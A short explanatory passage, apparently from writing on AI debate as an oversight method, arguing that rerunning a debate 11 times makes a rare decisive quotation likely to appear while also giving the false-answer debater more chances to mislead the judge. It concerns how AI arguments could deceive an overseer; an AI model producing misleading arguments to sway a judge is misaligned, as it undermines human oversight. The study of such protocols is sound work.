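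Rerunning a debate can still help a judge who reads the transcripts for their arguments. Suppose the copy defending the truth finds a decisive quotation in only 20% of runs and loses the others. Over 11 runs, it will probably lose a majority vote, but there is a 91% chance that the quotation will appear at least once. A judge who checks the quotation against the source can then ignore the vote count. The copy defending the false answer also has 11 chances to produce a misleading argument, so one impressive speech shouldn't outweigh the other runs unless the judge can check its claims.
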